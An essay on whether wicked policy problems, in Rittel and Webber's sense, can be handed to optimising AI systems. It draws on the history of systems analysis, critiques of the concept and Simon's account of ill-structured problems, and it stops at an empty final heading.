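# Can wicked problems be delegated to optimising AI systems?

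## What wicked problems are and what an optimiser needs

A wicked problem is a policy or planning problem that has no definitive formulation, no stopping rule and no neutral test of success. Poverty and street crime are the usual examples. People disagree about what the problem is, what would count as an improvement, and when a government has done enough. Horst Rittel, a design theorist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the term this sense in the 1960s. In 1973 he and the city planner Melvin Webber set out the idea in an article in *Policy Sciences*, which became the journal's most cited. They were attacking a style of planning, borrowed from engineering, in which planners state the goal, list the options, predict what each would do and pick the best.

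Many AI systems follow the same method of searching a set of options for the one that scores highest on a given measure. These optimising systems can search far larger sets than any planning office of the 1960s could. Whether anyone can hand a wicked problem to one depends on who supplies the options and the measure, and on who has to accept the result.

### The systems analysts and their goals

Rittel's complaint grew out of the US government's use of systems analysis. During the Second World War, operations researchers used mathematics to get more out of limited military resources. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, later widened this approach into systems analysis, which had longer horizons, more variables and vaguer aims. RAND's Charles Hitch then took it to the Pentagon. According to the think tank Brookings (2021), he and Defense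 Secretary Robert McNamara introduced a budgeting system in 1961 called PPBS (planning, programming and budgeting), which began with a defence plan, identified alternative ways of meeting it and chose the cheapest adequate one. In the summer of 1965, President Lyndon Johnson ordered the rest of the government to adopt PPBS. Held (1966) reported in *PPBS comes to Washington* that every department now had to define its major objectives clearly and analyse alternative ways of pursuing them.

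Hitch himself had doubts about the step of defining objectives. In *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, Hitch (1953) observed that analysts had mostly chosen a payoff function by taking the first plausible one that occurred to them or, if several did, by trying them all and letting a commander compromise among the results. By 1960 he was arguing, in *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies*, that clarifying the objectives was part of the analyst's work, and he admitted that RAND had never begun a major systems study with satisfactory ones. A military client can manage without them at first because somebody at the top eventually says what the goal is, but a city has nobody in that position.

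California tried systems analysis on civilian problems before most of Washington did. In 1964 Governor Edmund Brown asked the state's aerospace companies to study crime, waste management, mass transport and information handling, and the state later added welfare. Ida Hoos, a sociologist at Berkeley, observed the studies first-hand with partial funding from NASA and described them in *A Critique on the Application of Systems Analysis to Social Problems* (1967). The contractors studying crime had six months. Engineers acquired titles such as "demography specialist" in fields they had, at best, minored in as undergraduates. Customers accepted a rocket part only if it met a specification, but no specification existed for a study of welfare, so a firm fulfilled its contract by delivering the volumes on time.

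In *Systems Analysis as a Technique for Solving Social Problems*, Hoos (1968) gave three reasons why she thought the transfer had gone badly. The welfare system looks different to the administrator, the recipient and the politician, so its definition depends on whom the analyst asks. Nobody "solves" health or transport, so the analyst starts and stops at arbitrary points, usually set by the size of the grant. The answers are also neither true nor false. All three points reappear in the 1973 paper, though Rittel had been presenting his own list at Berkeley since 1967. Hoos wrote as a polemicist and did not compare the California studies with ordinary planning, so her papers are better evidence for why the transfer went badly than for how much damage it did.

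The federal version also failed outside the Pentagon, but for reasons that give less support to the theory of wicked problems. In *Looking Back at PPBS*, Havens (1977), who had spent ten years in the federal budget offices, blamed a rushed start, a new process that never connected with the existing budget process, and the exclusion of the budget staff, who knew how allocation really worked. These are management faults that a better-run programme could have avoided. Havens also thought that the useful part of PPBS, the explicit analysis of costs, benefits and trade-offs, had survived inside the ordinary budget under other names. But he conceded that people often disagree about which effects of a programme are costs and which are benefits, and good management would not fix that.

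### The editorial and the ten properties

The term "wicked problems" first appeared in print in December 1967, in a guest editorial by C. West Churchman, who had co-written a standard textbook of operations research. Churchman (1967), in *Wicked Problems*, credited Rittel with the idea and described a class of social problems that are ill-formulated, with confusing information and many clients and decision makers who hold conflicting values. He argued that operations researchers find a rational solution to one piece of such a problem and leave the rest to a manager. This "tames the growl of the wicked problem", so the manager gets no warning before the problem does harm. Churchman thought that an analyst could not fix this by admitting the limits of the work, because the large computer program and the expensive months of data collection would still give the manager the impression that most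 of the problem was under control.

*Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) set out the idea in full. It contrasts wicked problems with tame ones, such as solving an equation, working out the structure of an unknown chemical compound, or forcing checkmate in five moves. In each of these tame problems, the task is clear, and so is whether someone has completed it. Tame problems can still be hard. A mathematical conjecture can remain unsolved for a century and still be tame, because people know what a proof would have to establish and can check one when it arrives. Rittel and Webber used "wicked" to mean something like "malignant" or "tricky", without implying malice.

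They listed ten properties of wicked problems:

1. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation. Poverty may mean low income, but low income may come from a weak economy or from a lack of skills, and behind the lack of skills may stand poor schools or poor health. Each way of saying what the problem is already points to a remedy.
2. It has no stopping rule. Planners can always try to do better, and they stop because time, money or patience has run out.
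3. Its solutions are good or bad, and never true or false. Chemists can check a proposed structure against criteria they share, whereas many parties have a claim to judge a plan and none has the power to set the criteria for the others.
4. It has no immediate and no ultimate test. A policy goes on having consequences for years, and the later ones may outweigh the benefits that officials counted at first.
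5. Every solution is a "one-shot operation". A government cannot build a freeway as a trial and then easily put it right, because the road stays and so do its effects on people's lives.
6. Nobody can list all the possible solutions or all the permissible moves. To reduce street crime a city might disarm its police, repeal the laws that make certain acts crimes or, in one of the authors' less serious suggestions, hand out free loot to would-be thieves.
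7. Every wicked problem is essentially unique. A city planning a subway may resemble San Francisco in its layout and still differ so much in where people live and how they commute that San Francisco's solution would be a poor guide.
8. Every wicked problem can be a symptom of another. Street crime may be a symptom of moral decay, of permissiveness or of a lack of opportunity, and treating it at too low a level may make the larger problem harder to deal with.
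9. People can explain the problem in many ways, and the explanation they choose determines the remedy. Too few police, too many police and too many guns are all explanations of street crime, and no procedure settles which is correct.
10. The planner has no right to be wrong. Scientists do not blame a colleague whose hypothesis fails, but the public holds planners liable for what their actions do to people.

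The number ten is not significant. Rittel listed eleven properties in *On the Planning Crisis*, a talk he gave in Karlsruhe in 1971, because he counted separately the point that every statement of the problem is also a statement of a solution. Several properties overlap, and later writers have doubted that the list describes a single category. In the same year as Rittel and Webber's paper, Herbert Simon wrote about a wider class, which he called ill-structured problems, and treated them as open to much the same problem-solving methods as any others.

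### What counts as an optimising system

In its simplest form, an optimising system chooses *x* from a set *X* so as to maximise *f*(*x*). The set *X* is the solution space, meaning the options the system is able to consider, and constraints remove some of them. The function *f* is the objective function, which gives every option a score. People seldom care about an action for its own sake, so for a practical problem *f* usually has two parts. A model gives the probability *P*(*y* | *x*) that action *x* leads to outcome *y*, and a measure *u*(*y*) says how good that outcome is. The score is then the average over outcomes:

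*f*(*x*) = Σ *P*(*y* | *x*) · *u*(*y*), summed over all outcomes *y*.

*P* represents beliefs about cause and effect, and *u* represents values. Political scientists had described planning in nearly these terms well before Rittel. Edward Banfield's *Ends and Means in Planning* defines a rational decision as one made by listing the possible actions, identifying the consequences of each and choosing the action with the preferred consequences. Banfield added that no choice can be perfectly rational in this sense, because the list of possible actions may be infinite.

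Mathematical programming fits the definition most directly. In linear programming, *x* might be the quantities a factory makes of each product, the constraints are linear inequalities for labour and materials, and *f* is profit. According to *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023), mathematicians and economists in the United States and the Soviet Union developed the method during the Second World War for problems ranging from wood production to the allocation of air forces. Fitting a line to data is also optimisation. In that case, *x* is the slope and intercept, and the best line has the smallest sum of squared errors.

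An optimiser does not need a formula for *f*, as long as it can get a score for each option it tries. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) defines an optimiser as a rule that selects the next option to try based on the options tried so far and their scores. Reinforcement learning is similar, with *x* as a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) and *f* as the policy's expected total reward. Some reinforcement learners have no explicit model of cause and effect and learn by trial and error, usually in a simulator. Instead of a model, they need many repeatable trials, which are not possible with a freeway.

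Goal-directed AI agents, which plan and act through software tools over many steps, count as optimisers when somebody gives them a score to pursue. One experiment in *Do AI Agents Understand Computer Architecture?* (2026) shows how much that person has to provide. The instructions gave a language-model agent a bounded space of 15 variables, a score to minimise and one hard constraint. The agent could write its own search program and improve it from turn to turn. An external evaluator re-scored every design it submitted, so the agent could decide how to search but not what made a design good. *OptiCom* (2026), which breaks language-model-driven optimisers down into functions such as generating candidates, evaluating them and remembering past attempts, makes a similar distinction. The optimiser may change its evaluation procedure as it goes, but the procedure must stay consistent with the task's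 objective, and changing it does not redefine the problem.

Such an agent finds the best option among those it can reach. *Reachable Global Optimization in AI Systems* (2026) points out that tool failures, invalid actions and memory limits shrink the set of action sequences open to an agent. An agent planning a city's transport with a budgeting tool will not discover options the tool cannot represent, such as changing school hours so that fewer people travel at eight in the morning.

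A language model answering a question is a different case. Developers train it by optimisation, adjusting its parameters to reduce prediction error and then, usually, to raise its score in further rounds of feedback. But when an official asks it how to reduce homelessness, nobody has given it a set of housing policies or a measure to score them by, so its reply doesn't maximise anything the city has chosen. The model may well list and weigh several options before answering, but it has supplied the options and the criteria itself. An official who simply accepts the answer has delegated those choices along with the search.

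### Where the inputs run out

The table pairs each thing an optimiser needs with the properties of wicked problems that rule it out. The first property, the lack of a definitive formulation, is relevant to every row.

| Input | In a mate-in-five chess problem | In a wicked problem | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Every legal sequence of moves | Nobody can list them, and someone can always invent another | 6 |
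| Constraints | The rules of chess | No agreed set of permissible moves | 6 |
| Measure | Mate or no mate | The people affected judge the result, and they disagree | 3 |
| Model | Each move has a known effect | Rival explanations point to different remedies, and past cases are a poor guide | 7, 8, 9 |
| Test | Play the moves out on a board | Consequences keep arriving, and each trial changes the situation | 4, 5 |
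| Stopping rule | Stop at mate | Stop when time, money or patience runs out | 2 |

The tenth property has no row because an optimiser runs equally well whether or not anyone answers for the result.

A team can still fill in every row. It can choose 40 options, a budget limit and a single index of welfare, and the software will return an optimum. The software will also stop when further search yields too little or the computing budget runs out, but stopping the search does not resolve the problem. Rittel and Webber did not deny any of this. They wrote that talk of "optimal solutions" to social problems makes no sense "unless severe qualifications are imposed first", and they were concerned with who imposes them. An optimisation model needs a solution space, a system of constraints and a measure of performance. They called building the solution space and the measure "the wicked part of the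 problem", and thought it very likely matters more than the search that follows. Rittel had said more bluntly in Karlsruhe that operations research (OR) "starts once the wickedness is out of the problem."

Rittel thought that even constraints, which look like the least controversial of these inputs, always hide a decision to put up with something. In his example, a company that makes prefabricated building parts wants to deliver them by truck, and the lowest underpass in the area limits the height of the load. An analyst would enter that height as a fact, but the company could pay to raise the underpass or fly the part over it by helicopter. Treating the height as fixed is therefore a decision to put up with the underpass. Laufer and colleagues make a similar observation about options. A model for setting a regulatory fine may reduce the decision to a dollar amount, leaving out the bureaucratic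 and deliberative process that produces fines and the question of who ought to control it.

This is a strong argument against treating the formulation as clerical work, but a weaker one against optimisation, because a team can revise its options and its measure after seeing a first result, then run the search again. Rittel objected to that process over who does the revising.

### Three things to hand over

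Delegation here means handing over a job and accepting its result. A planning problem involves three jobs that people could delegate to a machine. The smallest is the search. People set the options, constraints, measure and model, and the machine finds the best option under them. If people delegate the formulation, the machine also proposes what the problem is, which options deserve attention and how to score them. If they delegate the decision, the machine's choice takes effect, either automatically or because officials approve whatever it recommends.

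One of these can be delegated without another, although people usually think of them as rising steps. A city that lets software retime its traffic lights every few minutes has handed over thousands of small decisions, while its engineers keep the formulation. The official with the homelessness question who then picks from the model's list has done roughly the reverse, handing over the formulation and keeping the decision. Havens drew part of this distinction when he separated making a decision from supplying the information for it. He thought it absurd to imagine that Lyndon Johnson, who wanted information from PPBS, would ever have let technicians and computers limit his political freedom of action.

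Rittel doubted that even the search for a solution could be fully delegated. He suggested that a knowledgeable person given a written description of a tame problem can solve it with no further information. If the same person is asked whether a company should launch a new product, they will soon need to ask about markets and existing production lines. Their later questions depend on how far they have got. For example, they need to know whether the third floor can carry five machines of a certain type only if they have already decided to buy them. To supply all the information in advance, the client would have to think through every possible solution, and would then have no need to delegate.

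The argument counts against a handover in which the client writes the brief and then waits for a solution. It has less force against a solver, human or machine, that can ask the client questions as it works. But each answer the client gives settles a little more of the formulation, and a solver that stops asking and supplies the answers itself has taken over the work of formulating the problem.

In 1971 Rittel described planning as alternating between generating variety, which means having ideas, and reducing it, which means judging them. He called having ideas the easiest thing in the world and allowed that a computer might help with it, but he said a computer could do nothing to help with judging. He offered this as a hypothesis and gave little argument for it beyond equating the reduction of variety with judgement. He did accept that one person may delegate judgement to another, provided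 the planner explains how they proceed, so that the person who delegated keeps some control.

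## Whether the category holds and how wickedness comes in degrees

In *De lömska lömska problemen* ("The wicked, wicked problems"), the philosophers Arrhenius and Roussos (2025) say they think the ten properties do not pick out a useful class of problems. Researchers often use the list roughly as a test for wickedness. Arrhenius and Roussos give as a typical case a 2022 article whose author goes through the list to establish that plastic pollution is a wicked problem. Their search of Google Scholar found more than 90,000 articles using the term, which writers have applied to corporate strategy, software design, urban poverty and climate change. If the two philosophers are right, a planner cannot rule out delegating a problem just by finding that it is wicked, and nobody can say in general whether wicked problems can be delegated. One would have to ask what makes a particular problem hard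 to hand over.

### The case against the category

Arrhenius and Roussos object first that Rittel and Webber compared social problems with a caricature of science, in which every problem is well defined, has a list of possible solutions and can be solved by following a procedure. Real science is messier. For example, climate modellers disagree about equilibrium climate sensitivity, the amount the planet eventually warms when carbon dioxide doubles. Their seemingly technical modelling choices affect later results that matter morally and politically.

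Rittel and Webber also wrote that the search for a scientific basis for social policy "is bound to fail". Arrhenius and Roussos reply that economists now test policies in field experiments, citing Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee, who shared the 2019 Nobel prize in economics for experiments on relieving poverty. They respond similarly to several of the ten properties. Every freeway is unique, but so is every patient, and doctors still learn from one how to treat the next. Criminologists look for the combination of causes of street crime that has the best evidence behind it, rather than a single correct explanation. And every action has consequences that go on for years, including actions taken on problems nobody would call wicked.

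These replies seriously weaken the claims about uniqueness, explanation and trial and error, even though Arrhenius and Roussos grant that it is hard to apply a result from one population to another. They don't affect the claim that people judge solutions by different values, which both philosophers accept. The charge of caricature also matters less for delegation than for the philosophy of science, because a fixed list of options, an agreed test and a rule for stopping describe quite well what an optimiser works with, even if they describe science badly.

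Their second objection is that the criteria are too vague. Analysts run out of time or money on trivial problems as well as complex ones, so the lack of a stopping rule does little to distinguish wicked problems from others. They count five of the ten properties that seem to hold for every social policy problem. Churchman had joked in his 1967 editorial that non-wicked problems might be confined to places of play, such as the nursery and the university.

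A strict reading has the opposite result. The political scientist Guy Peters, in a 2017 article that Arrhenius and Roussos discuss, requires a wicked problem to have all ten properties and two more, and he concludes that governments face relatively few of them. Peters and Tarpey (2019), in *Are wicked problems really so wicked?*, surveyed policy experts, who thought that few if any problems had every attribute. The survey records perceptions, so it cannot settle what the problems are like. But it is a problem for anyone who treats the list as a definition, since even specialists can find hardly anything that fits.

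A problem that fails the strict test may still be unfit for an optimiser. A city that closes a street to cars for a month can reopen it, so the closure is not a one-shot operation. But residents may still disagree about whether the month went well, and then the optimiser has no agreed score. Some of the properties are therefore worth keeping even if the list as a whole is not. Catrien Termeer and colleagues, as reported by Arrhenius and Roussos, suggest that Rittel and Webber meant the ten statements as arguments against a supposedly rational style of policymaking, and that later readers took them for the marks of a type of problem. That would explain why the list works so badly as a definition. *The wicked, wicked problems*, Arrhenius and Roussos's English summary of their own article, calls "wicked" "nothing more than a dramatic label".

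Other critics think the label describes something real but misidentifies its source. Turnbull and Hoppe (2018), in *Problematizing 'wickedness'*, replace wickedness with "problematicity", the distance between the people inquiring into a problem. This distance is mainly political and consists of differences in ideas, interests, institutions and practices. It makes a problem intractable only when people stay so far apart that they cannot reach even partial answers. Officials can often make progress by splitting the problem into smaller questions, settling some and negotiating over the rest.

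On this view, a problem's degree of difficulty is not fixed. Hoppe and Turnbull argue in *The politicality of problem structuring* that the same cluster of problems may look unstructured now and structured later, and that it stays structured only while a dominant group defines it that way. They also warn that people in power tend to favour structured problems, and sometimes declare a problem well structured while others still dispute what it is. Optimisation software makes this easy to do, because it returns an optimum whether or not anyone outside the office using it has accepted the measure it optimises.

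### What survives

*Wickedness and the anatomy of complexity* (Andersson and Törnberg, 2018) defends the category by describing a distinct type of system that produces wicked problems. The paper separates complex systems from complicated ones. A shoal of fish is complex because its patterns arise from many similar parts reacting to one another. A computer is complicated because it has many different parts that each do a job in a larger design, and none of them has interests of its own. Simulation works well on complex systems and engineering on complicated ones. Societies mix the two, since they contain elaborate organisations whose parts are people with their own aims, so the simplifying assumptions behind each method stop holding. This plausibly explains why interventions misfire, but two people could accept the explanation and still disagree about what an intervention was meant to achieve.

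Arrhenius and Roussos find it odd that the original list omits this second kind of disagreement. They agree with Peters that political conflict should count explicitly towards how wicked a problem is, and note that it varies a great deal. In some countries climate change is fiercely political, while the over-fertilisation of lakes and seas, also a complex problem, is much less so. Several proposed replacements for the ten properties rely on similar factors. Head (2022), in *The Rise of ‘Wicked Problems’*, uses complexity, uncertainty and divergence of values, each of which can be low, medium or high.

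The critics and defenders are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest. Conflict over values combined with uncertainty about causes is what remains of wickedness, and a problem can have more or less of either. According to Head, Hoppe denies that a sliding scale rescues the concept, because he thinks the behaviour of political actors, rather than any feature of the problem, makes a problem intractable. This matters for political theory, but either way, anyone deciding what to delegate has to find out how far the people concerned agree and how much anyone knows about the options' effects.

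### Two questions and four cases

In the 1990s Hoppe and Matthijs Hisschemöller turned these into a test with two axes, how certain people are of the relevant knowledge and how far they agree on values. The first concerns an optimiser's model, *P*(*y* | *x*), and the second its measure, *u*(*y*), so the test shows which of the two is missing.

Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, applies the test to AI. A computer scientist at University College London, she argues that AI research should take account of ecosystems and long-term effects as well as individual users. She gives one case for each combination:

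| | People agree on values | People disagree on values |
|---|---|---|
| Causes well understood | Aligning wind turbines | Anti-poaching patrols |
| Causes poorly understood | Ecosystem recovery | Precision farming |

Turbines in a wind farm take energy out of the wind that reaches the ones behind them, so the best angle for each depends on the others. The aim is to produce as much energy as possible. Engineers understand the physics, can measure the output directly, and can turn a badly set turbine back. An operator could delegate the search for the best angles and probably the decision too, letting the software move the turbines without approval. The same isn't true of deciding whether to build the wind farm on a particular hill, which the neighbours may well disagree about.

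In the anti-poaching case, software plans ranger patrol routes and camera traps detect intruders. The technology works as its designers intended, but the cameras also record people who live in the area, and such monitoring has become part of a more militarised kind of conservation that treats subsistence practices as crimes. The optimiser has a usable model, but there is no shared measure of success. Pérez-Ortiz recommends working with several objectives at once and looking at the Pareto frontier, the set of options that cannot be improved on one criterion without getting worse on another. A machine could find the patrol plans for which any further cut in poaching would mean more intrusion on villagers, but only if somebody had made intrusion one of the criteria. People would still have to choose among those plans.

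Her longer analysis of this case casts doubt on its place in the table. Poachers adapt to better detection by moving elsewhere or becoming more violent. Communities that lose trust in the rangers may stop cooperating, and visible success in enforcement can draw money away from community programmes. Rangers may know quite well what a patrol plan will do to poaching next month but have little idea what it will do to the animals over twenty years, so whether the model counts as good depends on how far ahead they need to look.

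The difficulty with ecosystem recovery is mostly uncertainty about how the ecosystem will behave. People broadly want a damaged reef or forest to recover, but nobody can say with confidence how its species will interact, how long the effects will take to appear or whether the system is near a tipping point. Models trained on past data may fail in a climate that has no precedent. This is deep uncertainty, where people do not know the right causal model or cannot agree on it. One response that Pérez-Ortiz mentions is to minimise the largest regret, where a scheme's regret is how far it falls short of the best scheme under a given model. Suppose planting scheme A would restore 90 hectares if one model is right and 10 if another is, while scheme B would restore 70 and 60 respectively. An optimiser given only the first model picks A. But A's largest regret is 50 hectares (10 instead of 60) and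 B's is 20 (70 instead of 90), so minimising the largest regret favours B.

The rule is attractive because it needs no probabilities for the two models, and the calculation is still optimisation. But somebody has to decide which models to include, and a third model could reverse the choice. Pérez-Ortiz also accepts that methods of this kind may do worse at the task itself if conditions turn out to be ordinary. And people may agree less about values than they seem to, since a forest takes up land that somebody might want to farm.

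Precision farming uses AI to manage fertiliser, water and pests, and it performs well on measures such as yield per unit of input. Pérez-Ortiz places it among the fully wicked problems because of its effects beyond the field. Researchers don't know how decades of such farming would affect soil, biodiversity or market structure. She cites evidence that the benefits go overwhelmingly to large commercial farms, so the technology may speed up the shift to industrial monoculture. Agribusiness sees scalable efficiency, smallholders see a threat to their livelihoods and ecologists see species loss. A system that scores results field by field cannot detect any of this. For such problems she wants developers to monitor the wider effects and agree in advance on when to change or withdraw the system. She would also use AI mainly to explore possible futures, and she calls automated decision-making brittle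 under these conditions.

A farmer who wants to water one field at the lowest cost has a tame problem, but it is part of the wicked problem of how a country should farm. Asking whether farming is wicked is therefore too coarse a test for deciding what to delegate. The person deciding has to know how much of the larger problem the AI system's task covers, and whether doing that task well makes the rest of the problem better or worse.

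### Where the two axes fall short

In 2017, John Alford and Brian Head published a finer grid that sorts problems into nine types, from tame to very wicked. *Wicked and less wicked problems* (2021), a summary from the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG), describes its two dimensions. The first is whether decision makers know both the problem and the solution, only the problem, or neither. The second is whether the people involved share knowledge and interests, broadly agree but each hold only part of the knowledge, or are divided in both knowledge and interests.

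On this grid, conflict alone does not make a problem wicked. Head calls a problem "politically complex" when the problem and the solution are both known but the parties have conflicting interests. The patrols would belong in this category if their effects were well understood. The grid also covers cases where people agree but hold different pieces of the answer. The two-axis test would count these as cases of poor knowledge, but a system that collected the pieces could help a lot, whereas no amount of collecting would help with a reef that nobody understands.

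Alford and Head also list conditions that make a problem more likely to be wicked. One is a distribution of power that lets very powerful actors overwhelm weaker ones. The two-axis test can miss this. If the villagers near a reserve are never heard, an official may record high agreement on values and conclude that the patrol problem is ready for an optimiser.

Even with good categories, sorting a problem takes judgement. Claudio Lazo, Andrea Kerstens and Angela Greco reviewed the existing typologies in June 2026 and proposed another pair of dimensions, the complexity of the system and the divergence between stakeholders. ANZSOG's *Beyond wickedness in policy problems* (2026) illustrates their scheme with the Covid-19 pandemic, placing the allocation of hospital resources among the problems that need heavy analysis but involve little dispute. That seems right for moving staff and supplies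 between wards. But when ventilators run short, the same optimisation determines which patients get one, and people disagree deeply about how to choose them.

### Whether making a problem precise solves it

If wickedness comes in degrees, perhaps people can reduce it by stating the problem better. In *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) review ten problems that the AI2050 research programme wants solved by mid-century, from overcoming the technical limits of AI to governing it well. They argue that "suitably realistic and precise versions" of these problems are not wicked. They separate the parts of a problem that depend on facts from the parts that depend on values. Largely factual problems, they write, should have near-optimal solutions "given agreement on a loss function", an objective function that the system minimises.

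This works for some of the ten problems. Researchers trying to overcome a technical limitation in AI can test whether they have succeeded, by standards their colleagues share. But most of the argument depends on the condition that people agree on the loss function. Writing one down does not create that agreement, and a problem where people already agree was never very wicked with respect to values. Leech and colleagues concede much of this. They call the problems that directly involve human values, such as aligning AI with human goals and governing it, better candidates for wickedness. For example, a technology that helps informed voters control AI is progress only for people who prefer democracy.

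Solving a precise version of a problem can therefore solve the original or only a substitute for it. One way to tell is to ask the people who disagreed about the original whether they would count solving the precise version as progress. Replacing "run the wind farm well" with "maximise energy output" would probably pass. Suppose a reserve replaces "protect the wildlife fairly" with "cut recorded poaching by a third within this year's budget". A conservation charity might accept that. But the target counts a family's hunting for food as poaching, so whoever wrote it has decided the dispute against the family. The optimiser may then do very well on a problem that the family never agreed to.

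Precision can still help with questions of fact within the dispute. Both sides could accept a study of whether the patrols merely push poachers into the next reserve, and the answer might change some minds. But how much such answers help is doubtful. In *Wicked tendencies in policy problems*, Newman and Head (2017) looked at climate change, genetically modified foods and hydraulic fracturing, three debates in which scientific knowledge is central. They concluded that a problem can have wicked tendencies however much scientific information decision makers have, and that more information is unlikely to be enough. Three cases chosen for being controversial cannot show how often better facts end an argument, but they do show that an argument can continue even when facts are plentiful.

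People can also come to accept a precise version of a problem over time. Leech and colleagues give city plumbing as their example of a problem that isn't wicked, since engineers know how to design a near-optimal network of pipes. Hoppe and Turnbull attribute to Herbert Simon the view that such well-structured problems are ill-structured ones that people have already worked through, often over a long period. Once a city has settled who gets clean water and who pays for it, it can safely leave the pipe layout to software, but searching through layouts would not have settled either question.

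## Formulating the problem

Rittel and Webber thought that formulating a wicked problem and solving it are the same activity, because each statement of the problem already points to a remedy. A city can formulate its pipe layout problem before handing it to an optimising system, but nobody can separate the two steps this way for a wicked problem. On their view, people will have done most of the work before a system that needs a formulation can start.

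Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, argued that a machine does not have to wait for people to formulate a problem. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) considers whether problems without a clear structure are closed to AI in some way that structured ones are not, and concludes that they aren't. Simon did not cite Rittel, and his examples, such as designing a house, are ill-structured without obviously being wicked. But if his argument works, it removes one of the main reasons for thinking that people have to do the formulating.

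### Six marks of a well-structured problem

Simon thought a formal definition of a well-structured problem was impossible, so he listed six marks that such a problem has to a greater or lesser extent:

1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a machine could apply it.
2. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state it might reach or consider along the way. Simon calls this representation a problem space.
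3. The solver can represent the moves between states, including illegal moves that it may want to consider.
4. It can represent anything it might learn about the problem.
5. If the problem involves acting on the world, the representation predicts the effects of each action with complete accuracy.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

The fourth mark is hard to establish even for proving a theorem in formal logic, which otherwise looks like a perfect example because a proof checker supplies the test. A mathematician who is stuck may reason about the logical system from outside, build a model of it or borrow the pattern of another proof, and nobody can specify in advance everything they might use. Simon thought ingenuity generally means leaving the original problem space in this way. He did not consider this uniquely human, because programs had already used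 analogies to find proofs.

By these criteria, a whole game of chess is ill-structured, though a mate in five may be tame. Every position has a best move in principle, but no player can calculate it, so a program maximises an approximate score and may still lose. Its moves are irrevocable, and when the opponent replies in a way it did not predict, it has to work out again what its problem is.

Simon concluded that people hardly ever encounter well-structured problems. They add the structure when they prepare a problem for a solver. His view is close to Rittel's, and he accepted that much of the effort goes into structuring. But he rejected the stronger claim that structuring is all the real problem solving, using an argument from his earlier work with Allen Newell. Someone who faces a series of tasks of the same kind can reuse the structure from the first task, so if structuring were all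 the work, only the first task would be a problem. This argument is convincing for logic puzzles but less convincing against Rittel and Webber, because an essentially unique problem is not followed by a second task that could reuse its structure. However, Rittel and Webber probably overstated how unique wicked problems are, as Arrhenius and Roussos argued.

### A machine that rewrites its own problem

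An architect begins with almost no constraints. The client mentions some needs and a budget, but Simon remarks that the architect will multiply the budget by 1.5 or 2 before accepting it. There is no test yet for judging a finished design. Nobody could list all the options either, because they would include structures such as geodesic domes and materials such as camel hides and ice.

The architect arrives at a design by dividing up the task and recalling what each part involves. Thinking of a house brings to mind a floor plan and a structure, the structure brings to mind supports, roofing and utilities, and the utilities bring to mind plumbing, heating and wiring. The architect then recalls that the heating should keep the rooms at 70 degrees when the temperature outside is 5 below zero. This is an ordinary engineering problem, with a requirement that nobody stated at the start.

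Simon's proposed machine works in the same way, alternating between two parts. One is a problem solver, which works on a small, well-structured problem made up of the current goals, constraints and ways of generating options. The other is a "noticing and evoking" mechanism, which detects familiar features in the current problem or the outside world, retrieves what the memory holds about them, and interrupts the solver to add a constraint, a subgoal or a new source of options. The solver then continues with the changed problem. Simon divided the work because a processor can use only a little information at a time, and most of a large memory is irrelevant at that moment. Any problem that draws on so much knowledge will look ill-structured to the solver, and he suggested that this may be the only difference between ill-structured and well-structured problems.

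This is a good answer to Rittel and Webber's point that nobody can list all the possible solutions. The machine doesn't need a list, because it can add an option whenever something suggests one. But its result is only the best of the options that came up, so it can't be called the optimum. Simon acknowledged some related drawbacks. A final design may break a requirement that an earlier draft met, some criteria may never come to mind, and an architect who starts with the façade will produce a different house from one who starts with the floor plan.

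Rittel and Webber also said that nobody can list the permissible moves, and Simon's answer to this point is weaker. Chess players may consider an illegal move while they think, but the rules determine which moves they can make. A city considering whether to disarm its police can consult its laws, but it might also change them.

To show that his account was realistic, Simon quoted a description from the 1920s of how the British Admiralty designed a battleship. The First Sea Lord and an assistant outlined the speed, range, weapons and armour they wanted. Naval constructors sketched alternative schemes with their sizes and costs, and the Sea Lords agreed on the general lines of the ship. Engineers then placed the engines and funnels, the ordnance department placed the guns, and specialists in torpedoes, wiring, boats, signals and navigation followed. About fourteen departments took part, each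 with a fairly well-structured task, though nobody could have specified the whole ship at the outset. The departments together served as the long-term memory in Simon's account, and consulting a specialist was equivalent to evoking something from that memory.

Simon thought that the programs of his day mainly lacked a very large memory whose contents could keep changing the problem. What a language model has learned from its training text serves as such a memory, and the model can add to it while working by searching the web or reading a tool's error message. An agent built on such a model can write a list of subgoals, attempt the first, find that something has gone wrong and rewrite the list. This is close to Simon's design, although one neural network does both the solving and the evoking. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental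 Planning under Deep Uncertainty*, review planners of this sort. Some break a task into subproblems and solve them in turn, and others repeatedly revise a plan in response to feedback. They criticise these planners for high costs, plans that fail to scale up and feedback that does not reliably help. These are faults of performance, which better models can reduce, and they don't count against the design.

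Simon's optimism about theorem proving has held up too. He reported that the provers of 1973 usually failed on difficult theorems. *Agentic World Analysis (AWA)* (2026) cites AI systems that solve open mathematical problems, and it proposes using agents for the much less structured task of reasoning about how different actors would decide and generating future scenarios from that.

### The missing client

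In both of Simon's design examples, someone can accept the design. The architect's client may be vague about what they want, but can look at a drawing and approve it. When their requirements overlapped, the Admiralty's departments held round-table conferences to find the compromises that would least impair the ship's value, then submitted the design to the Board for approval. The gunners and engineers wanted different things for the same ship, and their superiors could settle the disagreement.

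Homelessness has no such client. Suppose a tenants' union says the problem is eviction and a landlords' association says it is a shortage of building land. A machine like Simon's could retrieve both statements and much evidence about each, and it could work on either problem or some mixture. But it cannot find out by retrieving more which one the city has adopted as its brief, because the city has not adopted one. The architect's problem lacks Simon's first mark, the definite test, because nobody has worked one out yet, whereas the city's problem lacks it because several groups have worked out different tests. A larger memory would not settle who has the authority to choose between them.

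Simon's suggestion that the two kinds of problem differ only in the size of the knowledge base therefore seems wrong for homelessness, though it seems right for designing a house. It still applies to much policy work, because officials often formulate a problem badly when they don't know about a relevant law, a similar scheme elsewhere or a group that their plan would affect, and a machine can supply that information.

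### The charge of circularity

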